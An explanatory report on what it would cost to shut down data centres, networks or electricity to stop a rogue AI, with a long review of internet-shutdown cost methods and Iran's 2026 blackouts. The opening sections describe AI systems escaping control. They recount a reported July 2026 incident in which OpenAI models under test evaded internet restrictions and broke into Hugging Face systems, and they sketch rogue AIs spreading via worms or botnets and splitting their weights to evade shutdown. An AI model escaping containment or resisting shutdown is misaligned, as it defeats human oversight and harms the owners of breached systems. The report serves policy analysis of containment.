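# The Economic Cost of Shutting Down the Internet or Data Centres to Stop a Rogue AI

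## What could be switched off, and what counts as the cost?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside its operators' control and against human interests. If one began to attack, a government or a company might try to stop it by cutting off its computers, its network links and, as a last resort, its electricity. Hospitals, banks and shops often rely on the same networks and data centres (large buildings full of servers) as AI systems, so switching them off would also do harm.

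A shutdown is a deliberate order to cut network access or computing, whereas an outage is an unintended failure, such as a faulty software update or a damaged cable. No government has yet cut off a country's internet or electricity to stop an AI system, so cost estimates have to draw on outages and on shutdowns that governments ordered for other reasons. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls research on how to respond to a rogue AI nascent and dates most of the directly relevant work to the past year.

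At least one real escape has happened on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* relays OpenAI's account that its products stayed available throughout. The episode is evidence that controls can fail, but it can't be used to estimate the cost of a wide shutdown.

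### One program, many machines

An AI model is a large file of numbers (its weights) plus the software that runs it. Any computer with enough suitable chips can run a copy, and a company with many customers runs many copies at once. The company can turn off individual servers, but there is no single switch that turns them all off, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

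An ordinary commercial AI service can be spread across many sites, as the Claude models show. Anthropic trains and runs them on three kinds of chip and sells them through the three largest cloud platforms, which rent out computing (Anthropic, 2026). One of these platforms, Amazon's AWS, groups its data centres into regions and operates each region as a unit. According to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, the system can automatically pass a customer's request from the region where it arrives to another, and under a "global" setting the request may go to any commercial region. AWS also documents a European version of the service that sends requests for one Claude model to six regions. If a government powered down one of the six, the other five might well answer the same requests.

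That sort of spread is much easier to stop than copies outside the operator's control, because the operator knows where the model runs and can withdraw it everywhere. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, describes a harder case in which an AI spreads a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. People then have to interrupt all the copies at the same time, device by device. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes an optimistic scenario in which a rogue AI has reached only a few data centres that are easy to find. In its pessimistic scenario, many copies run on personal computers or on a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and tracking them all down could be "effectively impossible".

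A hijacked computer continues to do its owner's work, so switching it off has an economic cost. For example, switching off a hospital server to stop a hidden copy of the AI would also cut off access to the patient records on it.

It is unclear how far a powerful model could spread this way. Gruetzemacher describes a system that splits its weights across many consumer devices and reassembles itself later, but concedes that running it that way might take too much computation and be too slow. This is a thought experiment that nobody has demonstrated. Still, an official who cannot rule it out has a reason to order a broader shutdown than the known copies would require.

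### From one model to the power grid

Containment means stopping an AI from spreading or acting further, without necessarily removing it. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes according to what they do to critical infrastructure:

- Class 0 imposes no serious restrictions on infrastructure, and goes no further than disrupting a single data centre.
- Class 1 restricts infrastructure in earnest. Authorities shut cloud regions, cut or divide networks, or disable autonomous robots.
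- Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power and production.

The classes are rough order-of-magnitude steps in severity. Gruetzemacher gives no money figures for them and acknowledges that the boundaries are unclear. Isolation here means cutting a network, region or country off from everything else while its internal connections keep running. A blackout removes nearly all internet access in an area. The main measures fit into the classes roughly as follows, from narrowest to widest.

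| Measure | Class | Who loses service |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one model | 0 | The model's customers, and the customers of any product that relies on it |
| Power down one data centre | 0 | Every organisation with software or data in the building and no working copy elsewhere |
| Close a cloud region | 1 | All tenants of the region, plus firms elsewhere whose software depends on it |
| Isolate a network or country | 1 | People inside who need outside services, and people outside who need services inside |
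| Black out the internet | 1, shading into 2 | Nearly everyone in the area, and whoever trades with them |
| Cut electricity | 2 | Everyone on that part of the grid, including people who never go online |

Even the top row contains finer steps. According to Axios, the software company Salesforce sells a tool that can halt a single request, one AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) or a whole company account. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists steps a developer can take before withdrawing a model altogether: blocking particular users, capping the number of requests per hour, filtering outputs and forbidding high-stakes uses. In one hypothetical scenario, the company caps requests for everybody except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. In another, it cuts off these customers too, because attackers might take over their accounts.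 A developer can therefore spare the most critical users only while it trusts that their accounts are secure.

None of this works on a model whose weights others already have. O'Brien and colleagues expect full withdrawal to break applications that depend on the model and, in certain industries, to cause significant economic harm or deaths. The number of firms at risk is growing quickly. Anthropic had more than 1,000 business customers each spending over $1 million a year by April 2026, double the number in February. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warns that a suspension could disrupt workflows overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are more exposed, since they are likely to depend on the same few models and have less money to spread across alternatives. Both work for security vendors and neither gives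 a figure, but their reasoning is plausible.

Processes the agent has already started may also continue after it is stopped. If it has sent a payment instruction to another system, for example, someone has to check whether that payment can still be stopped. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026, according to Gulf News, that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut agents off from the infrastructure that runs their models. Network cuts are therefore an option in incidents well short of a national emergency, although the cuts can be small in those cases.

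Gruetzemacher argues that an incident too big to contain at one data centre would probably involve many cooperating agents or copies in many places, so closing two or three data centres would rarely be enough. If that is right, the cost would stay modest while the AI was in one building, then jump to the cost of closing whole regions or networks, rather than rising gradually from row to row of the table.

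This argument is about likely incidents and has no data behind it. It also needs a qualification. A commercial model may run in six regions, but its operator can suspend it without closing any of them. The jump becomes necessary when the operator loses control of the copies, not just because they are distributed.

Gruetzemacher ranks the things an AI needs to survive in rough order of the collateral damage from switching them off, starting with the least: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. Power comes last because so much else depends on it. Class 2 measures would likely affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water, and Gruetzemacher would reserve them for when humanity's disempowerment is imminent.

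Cutting power to one site would be a much smaller step, but it may not work. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, think a power shutdown would be most wanted when a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could cut the power quickly and lawfully. Backup generation is another obstacle. In two recent events, on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection, so a power cut could black out the surrounding neighbourhood while the target kept running.

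Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, approach the matter from the other end and ask which capacities a government would need for an emergency shutdown. Their initial list has four entries:

- Tracking down rogue AIs, which means finding the physical hardware they run on, for example through internet addresses.
- Reducing their spread. Cloud providers, financial services and online work platforms could check that customers are real and human, and companies could find and fix security holes in advance.
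- Last-resort shutdown measures. If the AI is only in data centres, the authors consider this relatively straightforward technically. If it has spread to personal computers, they suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and pervasive cyber weapons. They do not know whether any of these would work.
- Circuit breakers, meaning fail-safe mechanisms in systems such as stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that an AI's failures do not cascade.

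Tracking affects the cost most, because good tracking would let a government shut down a single data centre, and a government without it would be more likely to shut down the grid. Pulse weapons are the only option on the list that can damage equipment, so some owners might have to buy new machines instead of just switching the old ones back on.

### The kinds of cost

Most estimates start from gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all final goods and services a country produces in a given period. GDP captures only some of the harm from a shutdown.

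- Lost and deferred output. A restaurant that cannot take bookings or cards on Tuesday never sells those dinners, and that output is lost. Someone who cannot order a sofa on Tuesday may order it on Thursday, in which case the output is only deferred and the year's GDP hardly changes. As a shutdown drags on, more of the deferred sales turn into lost ones, because buyers give up and perishable stock spoils.
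- Harm passed to suppliers and customers. A factory with perfectly good machines stands idle if its supplier cannot process orders. Gruetzemacher expects that digital disruption lasting days could bring tremendous supply-chain shocks or outright collapse. That is a judgement about an event without precedent, though modelling lends it some support: Gruetzemacher cites work by Jehn and colleagues (2025) on how global shocks, including a catastrophic loss of infrastructure to cyberattacks, would affect food supply, and reads it as a demonstration that supply chains are fragile.
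- Value to users that GDP omits. People pay nothing for most messages, maps and searches. GDP registers the advertising revenue and misses most of what the services are worth to the people who use them. Someone who cannot reach a sick parent during a blackout loses something real, and GDP may not move at all. Economists can estimate this value by asking how much money people would accept to go without a service.
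- Deaths and injuries. These follow from failures in medical care, water, food or heating; Gruetzemacher singles out gas supply in cold countries in midwinter. Analysts can report them separately or convert them into money, and the choice can dominate the total for a Class 2 measure.
- Restart costs. Staff have to check machines, restore data and replace what no longer works. The bill depends heavily on neutralisation, the removal of the AI together with any hidden copies.
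- Lasting loss of trust and investment. A firm that moves its servers abroad after a blackout does not necessarily return when the links do. This is probably the hardest item to measure, since firms move for many reasons.

The items overlap, so adding them all up counts some of the harm twice. A factory's missed sales and its supplier's missed sales are partly the same loss, and a fall in a company's share price already reflects the sales that investors expect it to lose.

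### Only the added harm counts

An attack and a shutdown would often hurt the same people on the same day. The self-inflicted cost is the harm the shutdown adds to what the attack would have caused anyway.

Suppose a shop sells $1,000 of goods a day, $700 of it by card. On Monday the attack disables its card system, and the shop takes only $300, all in cash. On Tuesday the government shuts down the internet, and the shop still takes $300, so the shutdown has added nothing to the loss. If the shutdown also stops the shop from ordering bread, and takings fall to $200, the shutdown has caused the extra $100 loss.

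The attack had not reached the card system of a similar shop across the street. That shop's takings drop from $1,000 to $300 on Tuesday, and the shutdown caused the whole $700 loss. Later losses count as a cost of the shutdown only for as long as the card system would otherwise have kept working. If the attack would have disabled it on Thursday, only the losses from Tuesday and Wednesday count, $1,400 in all. The shutdown can also start to cost the first shop money partway through. If engineers could have repaired its card system by Wednesday and the blackout lasts until Friday, the shutdown costs that shop $700 a day from Wednesday on.

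Gruetzemacher also separates the damage from containment from the damage done by the rogue AI, and says recovery has to deal with both. The avoidable damage is the further damage the attack would do from the moment of decision if nobody shut anything down. It should be weighed against the cost of the shutdown, which is meant to prevent it.

The distinction changes how to read figures from past shutdowns, which compare a day without internet to a normal day. If an attack had already crippled payments and deliveries, a shutdown would do less further damage, so those figures would tend to overstate its self-inflicted cost. They could also understate it, because people may need the network more than usual during an attack to find a working hospital or warn each other. Which effect is larger would depend on the attack. After a false alarm, the entire loss is self-inflicted because there is no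 attack damage to subtract.

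## How is the cost of an internet shutdown calculated?

Researchers estimate the cost of an internet shutdown in two main ways. Accounting methods multiply a country's GDP by the length of the shutdown and by the share of the economy that counts as digital. Statistical methods compare countries and periods with shutdowns to those without, and attribute part of the difference in GDP to the shutdowns. Estimates for the same day offline can differ by a factor of several hundred.

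### The accounting formula

West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, set out the best-known formula at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. For a blackout of a whole country it is:

> cost = GDP × share of the year offline × digital share of the economy + multiplier effect

The share of the year offline is the number of days offline divided by 365. West took the digital share from projections by the Boston Consulting Group, a consultancy that added up internet-related spending and investment in each country. The projected shares range from 1.5% of GDP in Indonesia to 12.4% in the United Kingdom, with the United States at 5.4%.

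West adds the multiplier because firms outside the digital sector lose business too. It comes from John Quelch of Harvard Business School, who estimated in 2009 that each internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere. West applies this ratio to dollars, so each dollar of direct loss brings another $1.54 of indirect loss, and the total is 2.54 times the direct loss. This reading fits his American example, in which 6% of a GDP of $18.4 trillion is $1.1 trillion and a year offline costs $2.8 trillion, about 2.54 times as much.

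The formula depends on the type of shutdown. For a regional shutdown, West also multiplies by the share of the population living in that region. For a mobile internet shutdown, he multiplies by the share of people with mobile subscriptions. If a government blocks only free services such as WhatsApp or Facebook, he replaces the digital share with 0.23% of GDP, an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson and JooHee Oh of what free online services added to the American economy.

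West calls his results conservative because they leave out lost tax revenue, lower worker productivity and damage to investor confidence. But other parts of the formula can push the result too high, so it may not be a lower bound.

### A worked example

Suppose a country of 50 million people has a GDP of $365 billion a year, or $1 billion a day. Its digital economy makes up 5% of GDP, and the government shuts down the internet for one day.

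1. The country normally produces $1 billion in that time.
2. The digital share is 5%, so the direct loss is $50 million.
3. The multiplier adds 1.54 times $50 million, which is $77 million.
4. The total is $127 million, about 13% of the day's output or $2.54 per person.

The digital share is much less certain than this suggests. West notes that the McKinsey Global Institute put the British share at 5.4% in 2011, less than half of Boston Consulting Group's projection for 2016. For China the figures were 2.6% and 6.9%. Growth between the two dates explains some of the gap, but the firms may also have counted different things.

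The formula also counts all the output as lost, although some is only delayed. Multiplying the total by the share of output that is never made up corrects for this. The table does this for three digital shares, on the assumption that direct and indirect losses are equally easy to make up.

| Digital share | Nothing deferred | Half deferred | 80% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $51 million | $25 million | $10 million |
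| 5% | $127 million | $64 million | $25 million |
| 12% | $305 million | $152 million | $61 million |

The highest figure is 30 times the lowest for the same country and day. Dropping the multiplier would cut every figure by another 60%. West has no estimate of how much lost output people recover later, so the choice of column is a guess.

### Deloitte's losses per day

Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), which Facebook commissioned, avoids the digital share. It starts from elasticities, which measure how strongly output responds when something else changes by a given percentage. The calculation runs as follows:

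1. An earlier Deloitte study of 14 countries found that doubling mobile data use raised annual growth in GDP per head by 0.5 percentage points on average.
2. Deloitte assumes that cutting mobile data use to zero for a year would do equal damage in the other direction.
3. It divides the effect by 365 to get one day, and multiplies by GDP per head to get dollars.
4. It scales the result up to include fixed broadband, using the relative effects of fixed and mobile lines on GDP and the number of fixed connections in each country.

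Deloitte compared its results with those from two other methods. One uses national accounts data on internet-related spending and investment, much as West does. The other uses studies of how GDP changes when more people get broadband. All dollar figures in the table are daily losses per 10 million people, and the percentages are calculated from Deloitte's average GDP per head for each group.

| Connectivity of the country | Deloitte's estimate | Share of a day's GDP | From national accounts | From broadband access |
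|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $23.6 million | 2.0% | $45 million | $75.2 million |
| Medium | $6.6 million | 1.5% | $7.1 million | $28.3 million |
| Low | $0.6 million | 0.4% | $2.2 million | $10.5 million |

For poorly connected countries, the largest estimate is more than 17 times the smallest. Deloitte's method gives the imaginary country a loss of $3 million for the day if fewer than 49% of its people use the internet, but $33 million if slightly more than 49% do, because the country then moves into a higher-connectivity group. West's formula gave $127 million.

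Deloitte thinks its figures may be an upper bound for very short shutdowns, because the underlying studies measured effects over years. That is a fair point, but the assumption in step 2 could easily make the figures too low, since the last gigabyte someone uses is usually worth much less than the first. Someone who doubles their data use probably adds more video, but losing all of it also cuts off mobile payments and work email.

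Deloitte's country profiles also show a problem with West's formula for mobile shutdowns. Highly connected countries average 127 mobile subscriptions per 100 people. Unless an analyst caps that factor at 100%, the formula gives a higher cost for shutting down only the mobile internet than for shutting down the whole internet.

### The African version and the COST calculator

The Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA) adapted the accounting approach for Africa in 2017. According to The Register's *Cost of Africa's internet shutdowns?* (2017), its formula adds together the direct loss of internet GDP and the savings a country loses when it can't use digital tools. For instance, a shopkeeper who normally orders stock by phone app might have to close for the morning and travel to the wholesaler.

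CIPESA's framework also includes a term for country risk. Advocacy Assembly's *Measuring the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*, a toolkit for journalists and campaigners, describes it as a "disruption markup" on the cost of capital. If investors put $20 billion a year into a country and demand an extra 0.1 percentage points of return after a shutdown, that costs the country $20 million a year. The idea is sensible, but whoever does the calculation has to choose the markup. Advocacy Assembly notes that the framework's indirect costs are estimates because there is little evidence.

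NetBlocks, an organisation that monitors internet access, combined the methods of West and CIPESA in an online calculator called COST. A user picks a country, a duration and a type of shutdown, and COST returns a dollar figure. Advocacy Assembly describes the results as rough approximations based on economic data from 2020, and says that COST can't estimate regional shutdowns.

Top10VPN uses COST to estimate the worldwide cost of shutdowns each year, so its totals share COST's weaknesses. For regional shutdowns, it multiplies the national cost by the region's share of national output. This is better than using the region's share of the population, as West does, because a capital with 10% of a country's people may well produce 30% of its output.

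### The NetLoss calculator

Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024) used the statistical approach in *Net Loss*. They worked at the Internet Society, a non-profit that offers an online calculator, also called NetLoss, based on this approach. They used panel data, meaning repeated observations of the same countries, for 92 countries from 2019 to 2022.

Governments don't shut down networks at random, which makes the comparison difficult. GDP per head averaged about $7,500 in the observations with a shutdown and $23,300 in those without, and protests and riots were more common where there were shutdowns. If a government cuts off the internet in the same week that rioters burn down a market, output falls for both reasons, and a simple comparison would overstate the cost of the shutdown.

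Tagat and colleagues try to separate the two causes in two stages:

1. They predict how likely a shutdown was in each country and period. The predictors are earlier shutdowns, conflict events such as riots, elections, features of the country's internet market, and experts' ratings of the government's technical ability to cut access.
2. They regress GDP on the predicted shutdown instead of the actual one, along with inflation, education, urbanisation and the age structure of the population. They do the same for unemployment and foreign investment.

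This technique needs at least one factor that makes shutdowns more likely and affects the economy only through them. Tagat and colleagues propose elections and the government's technical ability. For elections to qualify, any dip in GDP around them would have to come from shutdowns.

Neither is likely to work. The evidence that elections leave growth unaffected comes from OECD countries, which are mostly rich, while shutdowns happen mostly in poorer ones. A disputed election there can frighten investors even if the internet stays on. In the published results, neither elections nor technical ability predicts shutdowns with statistical significance. Most of the predictive power comes from earlier shutdowns, but a country that has had several may be poorer because of them, or because of a long conflict that caused them.

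The treatment of unrest is an even bigger problem. Riots help to predict shutdowns in stage 1, but the GDP equation in stage 2 contains no measure of unrest. In effect, the method assumes that riots harm the economy only by prompting shutdowns, so it would count damage from the riots themselves, such as a burned market, as part of the cost of the shutdown.

### What the 15.6-point figure means

The summary of *Net Loss* links a one-point rise in the likelihood of a shutdown to a 15.6 percentage point fall in GDP per head. Taken literally, this figure implies that a seven-point rise would reduce GDP per head to zero.

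The mistake seems to be in the units. The shutdown variable is 0 without a shutdown and 1 with one, so the coefficient of -0.156 is the difference in the logarithm of GDP per head between the two cases. This means that GDP per head is about 14% lower with a shutdown. A rise of one percentage point in the likelihood of a shutdown goes with a fall of about 0.16% in GDP per head.

Even 14% is not credible as the cost of a shutdown. It equals 53 days of a country's entire output, yet the data include regional shutdowns and blocks on single services. The coefficient probably reflects the wars and political crises that accompany many shutdowns.

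The result is also fragile. It loses statistical significance once Tagat and colleagues control for Covid-19 cases. When they treat shutdowns as events and compare GDP before and after, the fall shrinks to about 1%, well within the margin of error. When they match cases with a shutdown to similar ones without, they find a fall of about 4%, with an even wider margin of error.

The regression has over 300,000 observations, but 92 countries over four years have only 368 annual GDP figures in total. Most of the rows seem to be individual conflict events, so a country with thousands of recorded protests appears in the data thousands of times.

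Tagat and colleagues also report that each extra day of shutdown costs $86.58 per person, which is more than their sample's average GDP per head of about $59 a day. Lasting damage could in principle explain that, but the calculations seem unreliable, because the article puts the cost of an extra day of shutdown in India at $68 million in one place and $8 billion in another. Tagat and colleagues also warn that their estimates are correlations and do not show causes. A shutdown may well lower GDP, but we can't tell by how much from this study.

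Internet Society (2025) describes a later version of the calculator, which relies on elections and previous shutdowns and still leaves unrest out of the GDP equation. It multiplies the estimated effect of one day of shutdown by the country's daily GDP and by the number of days. In an illustration with an assumed coefficient, a ten-day total shutdown in India would cost $83 million, about 0.03% of the country's output over those days.

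The Internet Society multiplies the loss by the share of that year's shutdowns that were of the same type (35% in the illustration). This step is hard to justify because, if India had blocked social media more often that year, the share would be smaller and the same blackout would appear to cost less.

The calculator also estimates effects on employment and foreign investment. For employment, it multiplies the change in the unemployment rate by the size of the labour force to get the change in the number of unemployed people. In the 2024 study, a shutdown was associated with an unemployment rate about 2.2 percentage points higher, with most of the increase among men. This estimate is open to the same doubts as the GDP result. The effect on foreign investment was not statistically significant. Both outputs are annual, so a user should not multiply them by the number of days the shutdown lasts.

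The methods give very different estimates for India. West's formula, with a digital share of 5.6% and the multiplier, puts the cost of a nationwide blackout at 14% of each day's GDP. Deloitte's figure is about 0.4% for poorly connected countries, among which it includes India. The Internet Society's illustration gives 0.03%, less than one four-hundredth of the result from West's formula.

The cost of a complete national blackout is probably between the highest and lowest estimates, though this is a judgement and the range is very wide. West's estimate is probably too high for a single day because it doesn't account for output that is postponed rather than lost. The Internet Society's is probably too low because many of the shutdowns in its data cut off only one region or service and would barely show in national GDP.

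### Where the assumptions fail

All these methods multiply a fixed daily cost by the number of days, so they can't show how losses depend on a shutdown's timing and length or continue after it ends. West counts a four-hour shutdown to stop exam cheating as a sixth of a day, even if it takes up half of office hours. Deloitte assumes that people use the internet equally throughout the year, but also mentions florists who missed orders because a disruption came just before Mother's Day. It expects longer shutdowns to cost more per day, though firms learn to work around a long shutdown, which would lower the daily cost. CIPESA's *Report Launch* (2017) says that disruptions unsettle supply chains and that the losses persist far beyond the shutdown.

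The accounting formula uses the size of the digital sector as a proxy for how much the whole economy depends on the internet. This can overstate or understate the cost of a shutdown. The formula counts a company's purchase of new servers as internet-related investment, but a one-day blackout doesn't destroy the servers or necessarily cancel the order. A cement works that takes all its orders online may have to stop production, but the formula omits its output because cement isn't part of the digital sector.

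The multiplier doesn't solve this, because it describes how many jobs the internet sector supports over time, not how many stop when the connection fails. For example, a café next to a software company can still sell lunch during a shutdown. Deloitte cites a study of outages in American manufacturing in which each dollar of lost revenue cost connected industries about 66 cents (the text prints "0.66 cents", presumably a mistake). At that ratio, the day's shutdown in the imaginary country would cost $83 million instead of $127 million.

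The methods also differ in how much of the informal economy they include. Many people in poorer countries find work and take payments by phone without appearing fully in official statistics. CIPIT's *Intentional Internet Disruptions in Africa* (2023), from a research centre in Nairobi, links greater internet use in sub-Saharan Africa to faster growth of the shadow economy. According to Quartz's *Internet shutdowns are increasingly taking a toll on Africa's economies*, CIPESA's method takes informal work into account. The other methods leave most of it out, so they probably understate the harm to people whose earnings are off the books.

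Substitution, by contrast, reduces the loss. When the internet is down, people pay in cash, telephone their suppliers or post a cheque, so sales still happen, though more slowly. In a regional shutdown, customers may buy from a supplier elsewhere in the country, so the region loses more than the nation does. West's formula makes no deduction for these substitutions. Annual GDP reflects them, along with sales that people make up later in the year, which is an advantage of the statistical approach. However, a shutdown aimed at a rogue AI might also disable telephone networks and card terminals, leaving people with fewer substitutes than in most of the shutdowns in the data.

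None of the methods counts deaths. West writes that shutdowns endanger lives, and mentions that a mobile shutdown around a parade in Pakistan affected a major hospital, but his formula has no term for this. Suppose 100 people died during the blackout in the imaginary country because they could not call an ambulance. If the government values preventing a death at $2 million, those deaths add $200 million to the cost, more than the economic loss of $127 million.

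### Asking people what they would accept

Researchers can use surveys to value free services, which GDP mostly excludes. A survey might offer some respondents $5 to go without a messaging app for a month, others $20 and others $100. The share who accept each offer shows how the app's value varies across users, which lets researchers estimate an average. People tend to answer hypothetical questions carelessly, so researchers can make the offer real by paying some respondents and checking that they stay off the app.

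If 30 million people in the imaginary country use the internet, and they would want an average of $2 each to go a day without it, the blackout costs them $60 million. GDP figures could leave out nearly all of this loss.

Analysts can't simply add the $60 million to the $127 million. A freelance translator might ask for $80 because she would lose a day's pay, which is already included in lost output. To avoid counting such losses twice, the survey would have to ask only about private use.

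A survey of how much money people would accept to go offline would have to ask about losing every service at once. Someone may give up one messaging app for very little because another is available, so adding up the answers for single apps would understate the cost of a shutdown. The survey would also have to specify how long the shutdown lasts, because a person who wants $60 for a month offline won't necessarily accept $2 for one day, especially the day of a family emergency.

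West's formulas account for free services only through the 0.23% figure for free apps. Brynjolfsson and Oh's paper is about measuring the value of free goods, so the figure may reflect the services' value to users more than what the economy produces with them. West nevertheless treats it as lost GDP and applies the multiplier. In the imaginary country, blocking the free apps for a day would cost $2.3 million directly and $5.8 million in total, or about 12 cents per person.

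## What have government-ordered internet shutdowns cost?

Government-ordered internet shutdowns cost the world economy $19.7 billion in 2025, according to Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*. That total covers 212 major shutdowns in 28 countries, lasting a combined 120,095 hours. It is a model estimate from the COST calculator, not a measurement of lost sales or output.

According to ThePrint, Top10VPN is a site that reviews VPNs. These services route a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, which gets round many blocks, so the site has a commercial interest in the subject. It also openly opposes internet censorship. However, it publishes a data sheet listing every incident, so others can check what went into the calculation.

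### The yearly totals

The last column shows the country with the largest estimated loss and its share of the year's total, calculated from Top10VPN's figures.

| Year | Shutdowns | Hours | Cost | Costliest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 134 | 19,207 | $8.07 billion | Iraq (29%) |
| 2020 | 93 | 27,165 | $4.01 billion | India (70%) |
| 2021 | 51 | 34,595 | $5.62 billion | Myanmar (50%) |
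| 2022 | 114 | 46,788 | $24.61 billion | Russia (88%) |
| 2023 | 196 | 58,807 | $9.13 billion | Russia (44%) |
| 2024 | 167 | 70,451 | $7.69 billion | Pakistan (21%) |
| 2025 | 212 | 120,095 | $19.7 billion | Russia (60%) |

The cost depends much more on which country shuts down the internet than on the total hours of shutdown. In 2025 Russia lost $11.9 billion, Venezuela $1.91 billion and Myanmar $1.89 billion, together about 80% of that year's total. The drop after 2022 is also partly due to how Top10VPN counts social media blocks. It stops counting a block after 365 days, assuming that users have moved to other platforms by then, so Russia's 2022 blocks no longer appear in its figures although they are still in force.

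The reported shutdown hours are less reliable than they appear. TechRadar's *Government-imposed internet shutdowns cost over $7 billion in 2024* gives 88,788 hours for 2024, the figure Top10VPN published at the time. Top10VPN has since cut that figure by a fifth but left its cost estimate at $7.69 billion. Overlapping shutdowns in different regions also count separately, so one country can accumulate more than the 8,760 hours in a year.

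Blackouts made up 55,700 of the hours in 2025, social media blocks 54,026 and severe slowdowns 12,712 (these add up to 2% more than the stated total). The blocks may account for much of the estimated loss. ITIF's *Disconnected Progress* (2025) found that in Pakistan, four social media blocks accounted for 84% of the losses estimated with COST, and 14 blackouts for 16%. The estimates for blocks are probably too high, because Top10VPN counts every internet user in the area as affected, including people who never used the platform or who reached it through a VPN.

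Russia's total has a similar weakness. About $3.73 billion of it comes from a restriction that let only the first 16 kilobytes of many foreign-hosted websites load. Top10VPN counted the restriction as an outage of the platforms and calls the result a high-level approximation.

An hour of national blackout costs far more than the average shutdown hour in these totals, which was about $164,000 worldwide in 2025. Iran's shutdowns that year lasted 170 hours, according to United24 Media's *Russia cuts the internet more than any country on Earth in 2025*, and cost $214.7 million, according to Context's *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026). That is almost $1.3 million an hour.

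Most shutdowns are short. The 978 that the Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* has tracked since 2019 had a median length of seven hours. Governments order many of them to stop cheating in exams, and Top10VPN estimates that all exam shutdowns in 2025 together cost little more than $140 million. The main evidence on what it costs a large country to stay offline for months comes from Iran.

### Iran in 2026

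Iran's government imposed two national shutdowns in the first half of 2026. The first began at about 8 p.m. on 8 January, during nationwide protests, according to *Iran Internet partially restored May 2026* (2026) by Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. It lasted 20 days, according to SBS (2026), and partial access returned at the end of the month. The second followed the American and Israeli attacks of 28 February. NetBlocks counted 2,093 hours (about 87 days) of near-total isolation before access began to return on 26 May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran begins lifting internet blockade after historic blackout* (2026).

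The second shutdown's end date is less clear. Early in the recovery, NetBlocks measured traffic at more than a third of its normal level, while the network analysis firm Kentik measured less than 10% (Zaikova, *Iran begins restoring internet access after record 2093-hour blackout*). On 5 June, ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access* (2026) still described connections as extremely slow, with many platforms restricted. Losses presumably continued after 26 May, though at a lower rate.

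The shutdown's start date is also debatable. The Internet Society's tracker lists one national shutdown of almost 138 days from 8 January, including weeks of partial access partway through. Counting those weeks adds about 31 days and more than $1.1 billion to the estimated cost at COST's daily rate.

Iran's domestic network stayed on during the second shutdown and supported shopping, ride-hailing and education, according to Channels TV's *Iran Partially Restores Internet Access After Months-Long Shutdown* (2026). SBS, however, describes it as slow and limited to a few basic services. Access to the global internet stayed around 1% of its pre-war level. Officials or favoured firms with privileged connections may account for some of this remaining traffic, but traffic data alone cannot show who was using it.

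The shutdown, which news reports generally call a blackout, mainly cut Iran off from the global internet. The domestic network stayed on, so a Tehran resident could still order a taxi. If the government had switched off that network too, the daily cost would almost certainly have been higher.

### What Iran lost per day

Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, said on 26 January that the first shutdown cost the economy about $34.5 million a day, according to TRT Haber (2026). Top10VPN used COST to estimate the loss at $37.4 million a day. During the second shutdown, an official of Tehran's computer trade guild put daily losses at up to 50 trillion rials, or about $31 million, according to the Zambian Observer's *Iran internet shutdowns cost $31 million a day, official says*.

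Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated the direct loss at $30–40 million a day, but accounts of his estimate of the indirect loss differ. TRT Haber quotes him as putting it at $70–80 million, which would bring the total to $100–120 million. Iran Press News' *۲۴ ساعت بدون اینترنت* (2026) reports that total losses reach $80 million, including indirect effects. TRT Haber's version is somewhat more likely to be right because it is closer to a direct quotation, but it is a Turkish translation of an Iranian newspaper's report, so either total is possible.

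Published figures for Iran's GDP in dollars vary with the exchange rate used for the rial. For illustration, the table uses a round figure of $365 billion a year, or $1 billion a day.

| Estimate | Loss per day | Share of a day's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Trade guild official | up to $31 million | 3.1% |
| Minister, January | $34.5 million | 3.5% |
| COST | $37.4 million | 3.7% |
| Chamber, direct loss only | $30–40 million | 3–4% |
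| Chamber, if $70–80 million is the total | $70–80 million | 7–8% |
| Chamber, if indirect losses are extra | $100–120 million | 10–12% |

If GDP were $450 billion, every share would be about a fifth lower. The guild official's figure implies an exchange rate of about 1.6 million rials to the dollar. But if the GDP figure uses an official rate at which the rial is worth more, the loss was a larger share of GDP than calculated.

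Several of the estimates are close to $35 million, but their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. The press reports give no method for the officials' figures, which may come from a calculation much like COST's. The estimates may also measure different things. COST's $37.4 million includes indirect losses, so it should be compared with the Chamber's total, not its direct loss. It is between a third and a half of that total.

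Babel's *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions* (2026) puts the losses much lower, at more than $6 million a day, but doesn't say who calculated this figure. It may cover only the companies that lost their main sales channels.

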